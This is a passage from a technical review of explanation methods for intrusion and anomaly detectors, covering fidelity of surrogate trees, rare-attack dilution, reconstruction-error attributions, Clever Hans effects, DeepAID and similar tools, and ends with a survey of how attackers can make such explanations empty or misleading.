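Here $f$ is the classifier, $g$ is the tree and $\bar{f}$ is the average. R-squared is better at showing that the tree misses the rare class when that class is the only attack, because a tree that labels everything "normal" then scores about 0. It works less well when common attacks are also present. For example, if common attacks make up 10% of traffic and the rare one 0.1%, a tree that reproduces every decision except those on the rare attack still scores 0.989.

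Kumar and Thing built trees for four intrusion detectors. The table gives their results on a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices. The pruned trees come from Trustee's own pruning method, set to 10.

| Detector | Nodes in full tree | Fidelity | Nodes in pruned tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 133,377 | 0.786 | 37 | 0.721 |
| HorusEye | 45 | −1.365 | 1 | about 0 |
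| ENIDrift | 5 | 0.715 | 1 | about 0 |
| HELAD | 26,289 | 0.0 | 435 | 0.0 |

Nobody can read a tree with 133,377 nodes, so Kitsune's small tree is a reasonable bargain by this measure. But Kumar and Thing warn that a smaller tree can miss important branches. If pruning keeps the branches that handle the most inputs, a rare attack's branch is among the first to go, and fidelity barely registers the loss. (Pruning doesn't always lower fidelity. On CICIDS-2017, it raised Kitsune's from 0.843 to 0.919 and cut ENIDrift's from 0.929 to 0.53.)

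The pruned trees for HorusEye and ENIDrift have a single node, so they give the same output for every input. They are the global equivalent of a local explanation that assigns zero importance to every feature.

About 640,000 of the Mirai recording's 760,000 packets come from the attack period, so the figures don't directly measure performance on rare attacks. But the global explanation does point to a rare input that the data lack. Kitsune's tree relies mainly on the number and size of packets per time window, which suggests that Kitsune might miss a slower attack. In an earlier experiment that Kumar and Thing describe, slowing down the Mirai traffic lowered Kitsune's anomaly scores to the level of benign traffic. A local explanation of one fast attack might also list packet counts, but the tree shows that Kitsune relies on them in general.

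Kumar and Thing also checked whether the trees agree with local explanations. They took inputs that follow the same path through a tree, ran SHAP on them, and measured what share of the path's features were among SHAP's top features. For Kitsune, the share was 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1 on three paths. Kumar and Thing report an average of 0.167, but these numbers average 0.367, close to HorusEye's 0.381. Their conclusion that the two explanations agree for HorusEye and conflict for Kitsune therefore looks doubtful.

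The spread from 0.1 to 0.6 is more useful than the average because it suggests that a tree can match local explanations in one region of the data but not in another. The check required at least 300 inputs per path, which excludes the paths that a rare attack would follow. Running SHAP on the whole recording was also impractical. It took about 626 seconds for 1,000 packets, and at that rate the full run would have taken five and a half days.

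### Stability between runs

Global explanations also change more from run to run. Arreche and Abdallah produced each explanation three times and measured what share of the top features appeared all three times. They used the top 20 features for CICIDS-2017 and NSL-KDD, and the top 5 for RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021.

| Explanation | CICIDS-2017 | NSL-KDD | RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, all three methods | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
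| Global, DeepLift | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Global, Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Global, LRP | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The local figures are expected, since these methods have no random step and each run explained the same flow. The global runs covered collections of flows, and Arreche and Abdallah attribute the lower figures to chance differences between those collections. Retraining the network between runs would also lower the overlap, and the two causes can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

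A score of 0.55 means that 11 of the 20 features stayed in the list. Three random lists would share about 1.3 features on CICIDS-2017 and 4.8 on NSL-KDD, which has fewer features to choose from, so a score of 0.65 is less impressive on NSL-KDD than on CICIDS-2017.

Rare classes may contribute to the changes. In a sample of 1,000 flows, a class with a share of 0.1% is absent 37% of the time, appears once 37% of the time and appears twice 18% of the time. The average score of the feature that scores 0.8 on this class is then 0, 0.0008 or 0.0016, respectively. If the features near the bottom of the top 20 have average scores of that size, one rare flow can change which of them make the list.

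A ranking can be stable and still hide rare attacks, because it can leave out the same rare-class feature every time. Stability also doesn't guarantee that the listed features matter. LRP had the most stable global ranking on CICIDS-2017, but when Arreche and Abdallah removed its top features and retrained the network, accuracy stayed the same or rose. The remaining features may have included close substitutes for the removed ones.

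### The limits of a local explanation

A local explanation covers only one input, so other inputs cannot dilute it. If a feature has an attribution of 0.8 on an infiltration flow, the analyst sees 0.8, even if the next million flows are normal.

A local explanation holds only near the input it explains. Suppose the attribution for a port scan ranks the number of recent connections first, and the flow had 900 of them. The analyst learns that this number mattered, but not whether 90 would have been enough for the same classification, or whether the classifier uses the same feature for a scan spread over several days.

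Someone also has to request the explanation. Analysts normally do this for alerts, and a rare attack that the classifier labels "normal" doesn't raise an alert. Explaining every flow in advance would avoid this problem, and some methods can do it quickly. In Arreche and Abdallah's timings for 10,000 CICIDS-2017 flows, Integrated Gradients took 0.4 seconds and LRP took 0.9 seconds, while DeepLift took 22 minutes.

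Reading the results is much harder. Explaining even the 36 infiltration flows in the cleaned CICIDS-2017 would produce 36 lists of 78 numbers. Someone has to compare the lists to find a pattern across them, such as one feature that always comes first. Warnecke and colleagues found by such a comparison that the same sequence of instructions identified every GoldDream app. An explanation of one such app would have shown the sequence but not that it was typical of the family.

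### One summary per class

The simplest remedy is to average within each class. The 0.8 feature then keeps its score whether the class makes up 10% of the data or 0.001%. A designer who wants a single ranking can average the seven class averages of CICIDS-2017 with equal weight, which gives the feature 0.8/7, or about 0.11, well above 0.01.

Small classes make these averages noisy. If a feature's attribution varies between flows with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of its average is $0.4/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.07 for the 36 infiltration flows and 0.12 for the 11 Heartbleed flows. A feature with a true average of 0.8 would still stand out, but the rest of the top ten would be less reliable. If the other 77 features were irrelevant and varied independently by the same amount, the highest average among them on the Heartbleed flows would be about 0.3 by chance. Equal weighting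 carries this noise into the overall ranking. Near-identical flows increase the noise further because they provide fewer than $n$ independent observations.

The designer also has to choose whether to group flows by their true class or their predicted class. Outside a test set, only the prediction is available. The combined system that Wang tested caught about 4% of botnet flows. A summary of the flows it predicted to be botnet would describe that 4% and any false alarms, while most of the other 96% would be hidden in the summary for "normal" flows. On labelled test data, summarizing detected and missed attacks separately avoids this, but it divides a small class further.

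A class can also contain rare patterns. NSL-KDD sorts 38 kinds of attack into four classes, so an average over one class can dilute an unusual attack, just as an average over all traffic does.

### Clustering the explanations

Clustering groups inputs with similar explanations and doesn't need class labels. An analyst can inspect a few members of each group and look at the inputs that fit into no group.

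In outline, DeepCASE takes alerts that a detector has already raised and considers each one together with earlier alerts about the same machine. A neural network learns to predict an alert from the earlier ones and weights each of them by its relevance. These weights serve as the explanation. DeepCASE clusters alerts by their weights and context, an analyst labels the clusters, and new alerts inherit the label of a nearby cluster. DeepCASE passes an alert to an analyst if no cluster is close enough, if the network's prediction is too uncertain, or if the alert involves a type of event absent from training.

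Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, tested whether this still holds when attacks are rare. Their data came from an educational institution, where a rule-based detector raised 24.5 million alerts in about five weeks. There were no real incidents, so the team replayed ten successful attacks, which added 616 alerts. They then simulated the common practice in security centres of switching off rules that raise many irrelevant alerts. The table gives averages over five runs for the original data and three degrees of tuning.

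| Data | Other alerts per incident alert | Incident alerts recognised | Incident alerts left to an analyst | Other alerts left to an analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 31,500 | 0.3% | 99.2% | 104,133 |
| Light tuning | 5,500 | 0.5% | 98.4% | 171,200 |
| Medium tuning | 354 | 54.3% | 45.7% | 23,855 |
| Strict tuning | 127 | 71.7% | 28.3% | 11,642 |

Clustering kept the rare alerts from being hidden by averaging. In the unfiltered data, DeepCASE wrongly dismissed only about 3 incident alerts. But it sent the other unrecognised ones to the analyst in a set where 1 alert in 172 belonged to an attack. Strict tuning improved this to 1 in 68.

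The minimum cluster size probably contributes to the poor result on unfiltered data. The team chose settings separately for each version of the data, and the best minimum was 50 for the unfiltered version and 5 for the tuned ones. By their procedure, the training set should have held about 150 incident alerts, or 15 per attack on average, too few for most attacks to form a cluster of 50. This can't be the whole reason, because the lightly tuned data did almost as badly with a minimum of 5.

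Teuwen and colleagues also built control datasets that varied other properties, such as size and variety. In a regression over 80 runs, imbalance between incident and other alerts had by far the largest effect on performance, with a coefficient of −1.03 against −0.04 to 0.01 for the rest. They left out imbalance between types of alert because it overlapped too much with the other variables, so this second imbalance may account for part of the effect. Settings also affected performance. With DeepCASE's defaults, macro F1, which weights both classes equally, fell from 0.854 to 0.447 on the strictly tuned data. The absolute results are optimistic because the team copied some incident alerts from the test set into the training set.

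To test the explanations, an expert marked which earlier alerts were relevant to each incident alert, and the team compared these marks with DeepCASE's weights using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same pattern of weights and 0 means no overlap. About a quarter of the explanations matched the expert's marks exactly, and about half scored 0.75 or more. On the unfiltered data, about 30% scored 0.25 or less. Tuning brought the explanations closer to the expert's marks.

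That is some of the most direct evidence that rarity harms explanations, but it is limited. The team didn't use the control datasets in this part, so the improvement could come from something else that tuning changes. A second expert, who marked 11% of the cases, agreed with the first about as much as DeepCASE did. Agreement with an expert also doesn't measure faithfulness, so a low score may mean that DeepCASE used the wrong alerts or that its explanation correctly showed an odd way of reaching its result.

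Tuning removed 99.6% of the irrelevant alerts and practically none of the 616 incident alerts. However, an attack that triggers only disabled rules would leave no alert to cluster or explain.

### Turning counterfactuals into rules

*Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* combines many counterfactuals (flows altered so that the classifier changes its verdict) into global rules for one type of attack:

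1. Remove one type of attack from the training data and train the classifier on the rest.
2. Check that the classifier still detects the removed attack. For "Analysis", a class of probing attacks, its accuracy was 81.81%.
3. Generate several counterfactuals for each flow of that attack. A diffusion model, which produces realistic data by gradually removing noise, makes the altered flows.
4. Train a decision tree to separate the attack flows from their counterfactuals, which stand in for benign traffic.
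5. Keep the paths through nodes where more than 90% of the examples are benign, and read them as rules.

Because the tree covers only one type of attack, common attacks can't obscure a rare one. The rules also contain thresholds, which an attribution lacks. The study's other example is a flood of traffic that abuses LDAP, a directory service protocol. One rule classifies a flow as benign if, among other conditions, it has at least one ACK flag, its forward header length is at most 205, and its protocol number is above 3 and at most 11.

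The rules are risky as filters. TCP has protocol number 6 and UDP has 17, and both of the published LDAP rules exclude 17. A filter that let through only traffic matching those two rules would block all UDP traffic, including most ordinary DNS lookups. The tree can make this mistake because it is trained without real benign flows. A comparison tree trained with benign flows from the training data produced a single rule about the time between packets and the minimum packet length. The study describes this rule as too general because it fits many floods, but that generality might be an advantage in a filter. The abstract claims effective filtering, but the experiments don't measure how much attack traffic the rules stop or how much benign traffic they block.

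For nearly every attack flow, the faster of the study's two diffusion models produced at least one counterfactual that the classifier labelled benign. But only about five of the ten attempts per flow succeeded on the dataset with the "Analysis" attack, and about four on the one with the LDAP attack. The counterfactuals differed from the original flows in about half of their features, which makes it hard to tell which changes mattered. One published example that the classifier labelled benign has inconsistent values, with a single forward packet, a maximum packet length of 0 bytes and a total length of 77,926 bytes.

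Generating several counterfactuals from each attack flow adds benign examples but no new attacks, so it only partly supports the study's suggestion that rules can come from a small number of attack flows. Ten counterfactuals for each of 36 infiltration flows would give the tree 360 benign examples, but still only 36 attacks. With a single attack flow, the tree could separate it perfectly from its ten altered copies and produce a rule that fits no other attack.

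## Can an explanation be trusted when the input is unlike the training data?

A classifier trained on five kinds of traffic gives every input one of five labels, even if the input resembles none of them. Suppose a detector has learned that large uploads are often data theft, and a company starts using a new backup program. The detector labels the backup "attack", and the attribution ranks the number of bytes sent as the most important feature. The upload may be larger than anything in the training data, in which case the label is little more than a guess, but an analyst may conclude from the attribution that the upload looks like theft.

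The attribution explains why the classifier gave this label, not why the input is unusual. The two are easy to confuse here because the bytes sent explain both, but in other cases the explanations involve different features. For example, a detector that ignores the protocol may label a flow "normal" because its packet sizes are ordinary, even though its protocol never occurred in training. A faithful attribution then lists the packet sizes and gives the protocol a score of 0, although the protocol is the only unusual thing about the flow.

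Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue in *DeepAID* that because some detectors learn only from normal data, with no examples of attacks, explanations of their outputs should show why an input deviates from normal, not why it belongs to an "attack" class.

### Confident labels without evidence

Let $x$ be the number of bytes sent, scaled so that the largest upload in the training data is 1, and suppose the detector computes a raw score $z = 4x - 2$. At $x = 1$, this gives a probability of attack of 0.88. A backup 20 times larger has a raw score of 78 and a probability that rounds to 1, higher than for any upload in the training data. Integrated Gradients correctly attributes the increase to the bytes sent, but no training example shows that the trend continues beyond $x = 1$.

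Sometimes the training data don't determine whether a feature counts for or against a label. Training adjusts each first-layer weight in proportion to the value of the feature it multiplies, so if a feature is 0 in every training example, its weights keep their random starting values unless the designer adds a penalty that shrinks them. If a new app has a 1 for that feature, the score shifts by a random amount, and it might shift the other way in a network trained from different starting values. An attribution that reports this effect is faithful to the classifier, but the effect has no basis in the training data.

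Black-box methods introduce more unfamiliar inputs, because the altered copies they test can be flows that could never occur. The classifier has to extrapolate on such copies, and an attacker can learn to recognise them. For an anomaly detector, an impossible copy is also anomalous in itself, so "removing" a feature can raise the anomaly score. The resulting explanation then credits that feature with making the input look normal.

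### Blaming the feature that did not change

Many anomaly detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on normal traffic should reconstruct normal inputs well and others badly, so the detector raises an alert when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Kitsune, one of the detectors that Kumar and Thing approximated with decision trees, works this way on more than 100 statistics per packet. The total error is a sum over features, so the features with the largest errors seem to explain the alert without a separate explanation method.

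An explanation based on reconstruction error can implicate the wrong feature even when there are only two. Suppose the number of requests sent and the number of replies received always match in normal traffic. An autoencoder that compresses both into one number can only reconstruct matching pairs. If an anomaly changes (1, 1) to (5, 1), the nearest matching pair is (3, 3). The squared errors are $(5-3)^2 = 4$ and $(1-3)^2 = 4$, so the explanation attributes half of the anomaly to the feature that didn't change.

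An autoencoder's reconstruction error can put most of the blame for an anomaly on a feature that did not change. If the second feature is normally three times the first, and an anomaly changes (1, 3) to (1, 13), the nearest pair that fits the rule is (4, 12). The squared errors are 9 for the first feature and 1 for the second, so the unchanged feature gets 90% of the blame. Redundant features reduce this problem. If $d$ features normally have the same value and one of them changes, that feature's share of the squared error is $1 - 1/d$, or 90% for ten features. A real autoencoder only approximates these nearest points, but its errors spread in the same way.

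Blaming both features equally for (5, 1) is a fair account of the detector's score, because the detector has learned only that the two should match. It is a mistake to read that explanation as an account of what changed. The same input could have started as (5, 5), with a drop in the second feature, and no method can recover what changed from the input and this detector alone. An analyst would need other information, such as a record that this machine normally sends one request at a time.

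Methods that compare the input with a reference have the same difficulty. The detector's score in the first example is $f(x) = (x_1 - x_2)^2/2$, which is 8 for (5, 1). Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values give the same attributions for this function, but those attributions depend on the reference.

| Reference | Detector's score for the reference | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
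| (0, 0) | 0 | 10 | −2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| (5, 5) | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The detector scores all four references as perfectly normal, and the attributions in every row add up to 8, as the completeness axiom requires. Yet the attribution shifts from one feature to the other depending on the reference. The −2 in the first row comes from an unrealistic copy of the input, (5, 0), which keeps the first feature at 5 but sets the second to 0. This copy scores 12.5, so the second feature appears to have made the input more normal. A baseline therefore has to be not only normal but also the right normal case for this input.

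### Right for the wrong reasons

Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for such errors in real images. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's gestures, and researchers use his name for models that give correct answers based on the wrong features. The team trained three kinds of detector on corrupted handwritten digits and on photographs of industrial products. The abnormal pixels are labelled in both datasets, so the team could compare the labels with explanations computed by a form of LRP.

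The "Clever Hans score" is detection accuracy minus explanation accuracy. Detection accuracy is the area under the ROC curve, which is 100% for perfect detection and 50% for guessing. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the explanation and the true abnormal pixels. For each detector, the table shows the category of product photographs with the highest score, which is in the last column.

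| Detector and category | Detection accuracy | Clever Hans score | Explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimator, wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | 32.1 |
| Autoencoder, bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 | 25.9 |
| Deep one-class model, toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |

Each detector fails in its own way:

- The kernel density estimator scores an image by its distance from the training images. With thousands of pixels, those distances become so similar that the score is close to the distance from the average training image. For wood, the grain contributes more to it than the small holes that are the actual defect.
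- The autoencoder reconstructs a large contamination in the centre of a bottle more easily than some undamaged detail at the edge, so the edge gets the blame.
- The deep one-class model measures distance between features that a network extracts from the image. These features discard some of the ways in which an image can be abnormal. For an open zipper, the model relies mostly on the border between fabric and background.

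Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the structure of the detectors causes most of these errors, so more training data wouldn't fix them. Training data can cause such errors too. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), a detector learned to treat photographs of horses as anomalies, and its explanations for some of them highlighted a watermark in the lower left corner instead of the horse.

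Averaging the three detectors' standardised scores helped somewhat. The deep model had the highest detection accuracy across the product categories, but the combined detector ranked first when the team also considered the Clever Hans score. The combined detector's explanations were still fairly far from the true defects.

However, cosine similarity can be low even when a detector uses the right pixels. If a defect covers 100 pixels and the detector relies equally on only 10 of them, every pixel in the explanation lies within the defect, but the similarity is only $\sqrt{10/100} \approx 0.32$, which is about the value for wood. The published images do show the wood grain dominating the explanation, so the conclusion seems right for that example, but the scores alone could not establish it.

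### A fault that showed up after deployment

The follow-up study shows how such a detector can harm its users. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), a preprint of the journal article *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues tested a simple detector that scores a product image by its distance to similar training images. The detector reached an F1 score above 0.9 on five product categories (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect).

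The pixel-level explanations looked mostly right because they concentrated on the defects, though they also assigned some relevance to the background. The team then expressed the same decisions in terms of spatial frequencies, which separate fine detail from broad shapes. This showed that the background relevance came mainly from fine detail unrelated to the defects.

To see whether this mattered, they replaced the program that shrinks the images before the detector processes them with one that smooths out fine detail and produces better images. The detector's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, also got noticeably worse.

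This is evidence in favour of explanations, since they revealed a weakness that did not show in the test scores. But an engineer who had looked only at the pixel-level explanations could easily have approved the detector. A security team faces a similar risk if it reads attributions for flow statistics while the detector depends on a quirk of the program that computes those statistics.

### Testing explanations against known answers

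Few datasets record which features make an input anomalous. Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023), in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, use two that do. One consists of the wire mesh images from the same collection of product photographs. The other contains financial records from a simulated company, with 32,337 normal entries for training and 86 fraudulent ones for testing. Auditing experts marked the features that indicate each fraud.

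The marks show what is wrong with the input, which may differ from what the detector used. If an explanation disagrees with them, either the explanation method or the detector could be at fault. Tritscher and colleagues try to rule out the detector as the cause by choosing detectors that perform well, but the bottle and toothbrush results show that high detection accuracy isn't enough. They recognised this, so they avoided the detectors from the 2020 Clever Hans study because of the spurious correlations, and passed over the best detector for the fraud data because it made decisions erratically. As a result, their tests cover favourable cases, whereas an analyst has to work with the detector already in place.

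They report cosine similarity and the area under the ROC curve, here computed over features instead of inputs. They prefer the ROC measure for detectors that need only a few of the abnormal features, because it puts more emphasis on the top of the ranking. But such detectors can still score poorly on it. In the example with 100 defective pixels, ten rank above the background and the other 90 tie with it at 0, so the area is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$, barely better than guessing. For an analyst who reads only ten features, a more useful measure is the share of the top ten that are truly abnormal, which would be 100% here.

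### Looking for the nearest normal input

DeepAID turns the question of why an input is unusual into a search. For an anomaly $x$, it looks for a reference $x^*$ that the detector accepts as normal and that differs from $x$ as little as possible, in as few features as possible:

$$\min_{x^*} \; \|x^* - x\|_2 + \lambda \, \|x^* - x\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad E(x^*) < t$$

Here $E$ is the reconstruction error, $t$ is the detector's threshold, the first term is the distance between the two inputs, and $\|x^* - x\|_0$ counts the features that differ. The explanation is the difference $x - x^*$. The feature count makes the problem very hard to solve exactly, so DeepAID approximates the solution. It runs up to 20 rounds, and in each one it adjusts the reference, keeps the change that matters most and resets the other features to their original values.

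For a network scan by the Mirai malware, the explanation shows about 100,000 packets from one sender in a five-second window, compared with 10,000 in the reference. An analyst can understand this more easily than an attribution of 0.6. For the detector to accept the traffic, the packet count would have to fall to roughly 10,000, and the other features in the explanation would have to change too. But 10,000 isn't a typical value, because the search deliberately stops just inside the threshold.

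Han and colleagues also applied DeepAID to DeepLog, which predicts the next entry in a system log and raises an alert if the actual entry is too unlikely. DeepAID first checks whether the last entry or an earlier one caused the alert, then replaces that entry. In one example, it replaced "failed to transfer block" with the message for a normal termination.

The explanations also helped find a fault in Kitsune. Some false alarms had very large reconstruction errors, which DeepAID traced to covariance features with values around $10^{28}$. These values came from an approximation in the program that computes the features. After the team replaced the approximation with an exact calculation, false alarms on the Mirai traffic fell from 1,556 to 79, while correct detections fell only from 66,597 to 66,476.

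Han and colleagues compared explanation methods by replacing the features named in each explanation and measuring how many anomalies the detector then accepted as normal. With 10% of the features replaced, DeepAID beat every other method by more than 50%. It was also stable between runs, and both it and DeepLift were at least 100 times faster than the other methods.

The comparison favours DeepAID in two ways. First, DeepAID searches for the kind of change that the test scores highly. For the anomaly (5, 1), changing either feature to match the other would make the detector classify it as normal, so an explanation that blames the unaltered feature gets a perfect score. Second, LIME, LEMNA and DeepLift explained a substitute classifier, which the team trained on normal data and artificial anomalies to imitate the detector. A test with known answers would have avoided both problems.

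### Distance to known classes

CADE explains inputs that have drifted away from the classes in the training data. It uses an encoder, a network trained on labelled examples, to represent each input as a point, and finds the centre of the nearest known class. It then alters the input's features and measures how the distance to that centre changes. CADE treats the features whose alteration brings the input closest to the centre as the ones that made it unusual.

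The distance to the nearest class can change even when every altered copy keeps the same label, which avoids one cause of empty explanations. But the nearest class may not be a meaningful comparison. A new malware family may be slightly closer to one old family than to another for no interesting reason, and the explanation would then list the new family's differences from an arbitrary old one.

In the DeepAID experiments, CADE generally identified the relevant features better than LIME and LEMNA but not as well as DeepLift or DeepAID, and its explanations varied between runs. However, those experiments used detectors trained only on normal data, whereas CADE's encoder needs labelled classes. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well CADE works for a classifier trained on several malware families.

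COIN explains an anomaly without querying the detector. It finds the anomaly's nearest neighbours in the normal training data, sorts them into clusters and trains a linear classifier to separate the anomaly from each cluster. It treats the features with large weights as the reason the input is unusual. Tritscher and colleagues point out that this requires a sensible measure of distance, so the user is in effect building a second anomaly detector. If the two detectors define normal differently, COIN can identify a real difference that played no part in the alert.

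### Explaining the second opinion

Alzubi and Stahl (2026), in *UNAD+*, combine an anomaly detector with a classifier. The system works in three stages:

1. A group of 100 anomaly detectors, trained only on benign traffic, votes on each flow. Detectors that did better in validation have more weight.
2. A random forest learns from the flows that the group labelled correctly, together with the original benign data, and corrects the group's mistakes.
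3. LIME explains the forest's decisions on single flows, and a decision tree summarises the forest as a whole.

On CICIDS-2017, the forest lowered the share of benign flows that raised an alert from 11.34% to 0.18%. F1 rose from 74.91% to 98.31%. (The reported precision of 99.44% and recall of 99.21% would give an F1 of 99.3%. A recall of about 97.2% would fit the F1, the accuracy and the area under the ROC curve, so the recall figure is probably a mistake.)

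The explanations describe how the forest classified a flow, not why the detectors first flagged it. The two stages also use different features: the detectors use 7 or 11 combinations of the original features, while the forest uses at most 30 of the original features themselves. An analyst therefore can't rely on these explanations to learn why a flow looked unlike normal traffic.

The forest also learns from attacks only after the first stage has caught them and someone has confirmed their labels, by which time they are no longer unknown. It had few examples of attacks that the first stage rarely catches, with only 8 infiltration flows and 1 SQL injection to learn from, and it could not improve detection of infiltration or web attacks. The forest has to extrapolate most on these flows, so LIME's explanations of them deserve the least trust.

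Alzubi and Stahl judged the explanations by inspecting representative cases, without known answers. They found that LIME highlighted meaningful traffic features and gave broadly consistent results. Misclassified attacks also received readable explanations, which they consider useful for debugging, so a readable explanation doesn't show that the label is right. The decision tree agreed with the forest more than 99% of the time, but a tree can reach that figure without ever identifying a rare attack.

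### When to separate detection from explanation

If a classifier has a fixed set of classes, a separate step has to check whether an input resembles the training data before anyone explains the label. An attribution can't do this, because it divides up the classifier's output the same way whether or not the training data support that output. For the backup program, the check would show an upload 20 times larger than any in the training data, and the analyst should see that comparison first. The explanation of the label "attack" is still useful to a designer who wants to know how the classifier behaves outside its training data.

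An anomaly detector's score indicates whether an input is familiar, so an explanation of the score should come from the same detector. A separate comparison with normal data, such as COIN's, can still help an analyst investigate an incident. It is a poor guide for a designer who wants to remove false alarms, because the detector may have reacted to something other than the differences the comparison shows.

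The check can go out of date. Once the whole company uses the backup program, the program's traffic is normal, but a detector trained earlier will still compare it with what used to be normal. A faithful explanation then describes a deviation that no longer matters. DeepAID's extension, Distiller, stores explanations with an expert's verdict on each. Han and colleagues suggest using Distiller to find false alarms that match no stored pattern, then retraining the detector on them.

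Distiller also shows the benefit of letting a classifier label an input "unknown". It starts by treating every explanation as a sign of an unforeseen threat, then learns from the expert which ones belong to known attacks. In a test with five known kinds of attack and one new one, an ordinary random forest labelled none of the new attacks as unknown, because it had no such class. Kitsune alone scored 28%. Distiller scored 73% with explanations of five features and 100% with fifteen. With ten known kinds of attack, it scored 52% with five features and 98% with fifteen.

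Those results need some caution because the experiment tested only one new kind of attack at a time and used dataset labels in place of a human expert. Distiller is also an add-on to Kitsune, so if it had received only Kitsune's alerts, it could not have recognised more attacks than Kitsune flagged. Either the test also gave Distiller flows that Kitsune had not flagged, or the two percentages measure different things.

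## How can an attacker exploit gaps in coverage?

An attacker can deliberately confuse a detector in the same way that a new backup program does by accident. The attacker can exploit an existing gap in coverage by submitting an input that the method can't explain, or create a new gap by tampering with the explanation of an ordinary input.

### What the attacker controls

*SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) sorts attacks by whether the attacker can change the input, the model, or the whole system that produces and displays explanations. Of the 31 attacks in its overview, 21 involve a changed input. Attackers also have different goals. A malware author wants to change the prediction, and may want to keep the explanation the same to avoid suspicion. Someone who supplies a detector that contains a hidden flaw wants to change only the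 explanations.

For the analyst, the result is an explanation that is empty, misleading or late.

| Result | What the attacker changes | What the attack relies on | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Input | Altered copies all get the same label, or the score equals the baseline's | Ability to submit an input |
| Misleading | Input | The explanation can change while the prediction stays the same | Model parameters, or predictions and explanations |
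| Misleading | Model | The method tests unrealistic copies, or the model has learned to produce false explanations | Control over training or deployment |
| Misleading | Whole system | The analyst trusts the display | Control over the software |
| Late | Input | Running time grows with the size or number of inputs | Ability to submit inputs |

### Empty explanations and missed attacks

Causing an empty explanation requires the least access, although some knowledge of the classifier helps. It also has the least direct evidence. Warnecke and colleagues tested explanation methods on ordinary files, not on files built to defeat them, so it is unknown how often an attacker could succeed.

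An attacker could try to leave an alert without an explanation. LIME is likely to return nothing useful if an app has many features that are each enough on their own for the detector to label it malicious. The detector still raises the alert, but an analyst who sees no reason for it may dismiss it.

Attacks that the classifier misses are a greater concern. The classifier labels them "benign", and perturbation methods explained benign verdicts worst in the 2020 experiment. This suggests that missed attacks are more likely than detected ones to get an empty explanation, but there are no separate results for missed attacks in the experiment.

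Whether LIME can explain a missed attack probably depends on how the attack evades detection. Suppose a classifier labels an app malicious if it has more suspicious features than harmless ones. An attacker takes an app with three suspicious features and adds three harmless ones, which changes the label to "benign". If LIME makes copies of the app and switches off each feature with probability 1/2, 34% of the copies have more suspicious features than harmless ones and are labeled malicious. LIME can compare these with the benign copies and show that the harmless features produced the verdict. If the attacker instead removes all three suspicious features, every copy is labeled benign and the explanation is empty.

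The published percentages don't settle the question either. VulDeePecker's recall of 80.2% means that it missed about 20% of the vulnerable snippets in its test data, yet only 0.2% of vulnerable snippets had too few copies in the opposite class. Warnecke and colleagues write only of the opposite class of the sample, which could mean opposite to the classifier's label or to the true label. If they mean the classifier's label, and the experiment included missed snippets at about the same rate as the test data, nearly all the missed snippets had enough copies, which counts against the inference. If they mean the true label, a missed snippet passes easily because copies labelled "not vulnerable" count towards the number it needs.

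### Misleading explanations from altered inputs

The basic attacks on white-box explanation methods date from around 2020. As Warnecke and colleagues describe them, Zhang and colleagues altered an input so that the classifier got it wrong while the explanation stayed close to the original. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, instead kept the prediction and steered the explanation towards one they chose. Both attacks need the model's parameters.

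These attacks are possible because an explanation can change much faster than a prediction. Suppose a detector's score is the larger of two scaled features, $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ is the rate of rejected connections and $x_2$ the number of recent connections. A small change in $x_2$ hardly affects the score but can switch the explanation from one feature to the other.

| Flow | Score | Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
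|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.79) | 0.80 | (1, 0) | (0.80, 0) | (0.405, 0.395) |
| (0.80, 0.81) | 0.81 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.81) | (0.40, 0.41) |

Both white-box methods move all the credit from one feature to the other, while the Shapley values barely change. Each white-box explanation follows correctly from its method's definition, but an analyst would still conclude that the detector had flagged two almost identical flows for different reasons.

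Noppel and Wressnegger collect the conditions that would rule out such jumps. One of them requires that if an altered input $\tilde{x}$ is close to $x$ and gets the same label, its explanation $h(\tilde{x})$ must be close to $h(x)$:

$$d(x, \tilde{x}) \leq \delta \;\text{ and }\; F(x) = F(\tilde{x}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad d\bigl(h(x), h(\tilde{x})\bigr) \leq \varepsilon$$

Here $F$ is the predicted class, $d$ is a measure of distance, and $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are the chosen limits. They found that different authors use the same name for different conditions of this sort, so explanations called "robust" in two papers may have been shown to meet different conditions.

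Newer attacks need less access to the model. The attack in *eXIAA* (Pesce and Wei, 2025) used only a model's predictions and explanations, and changed the input in a single step. On two pretrained image classifiers, explanations from saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and a version of DeepLift changed greatly while the predicted probabilities did not. This weakens the argument that an attacker must first obtain the model's parameters, but the attacker still has to see the explanations, which a security team would normally keep to itself.

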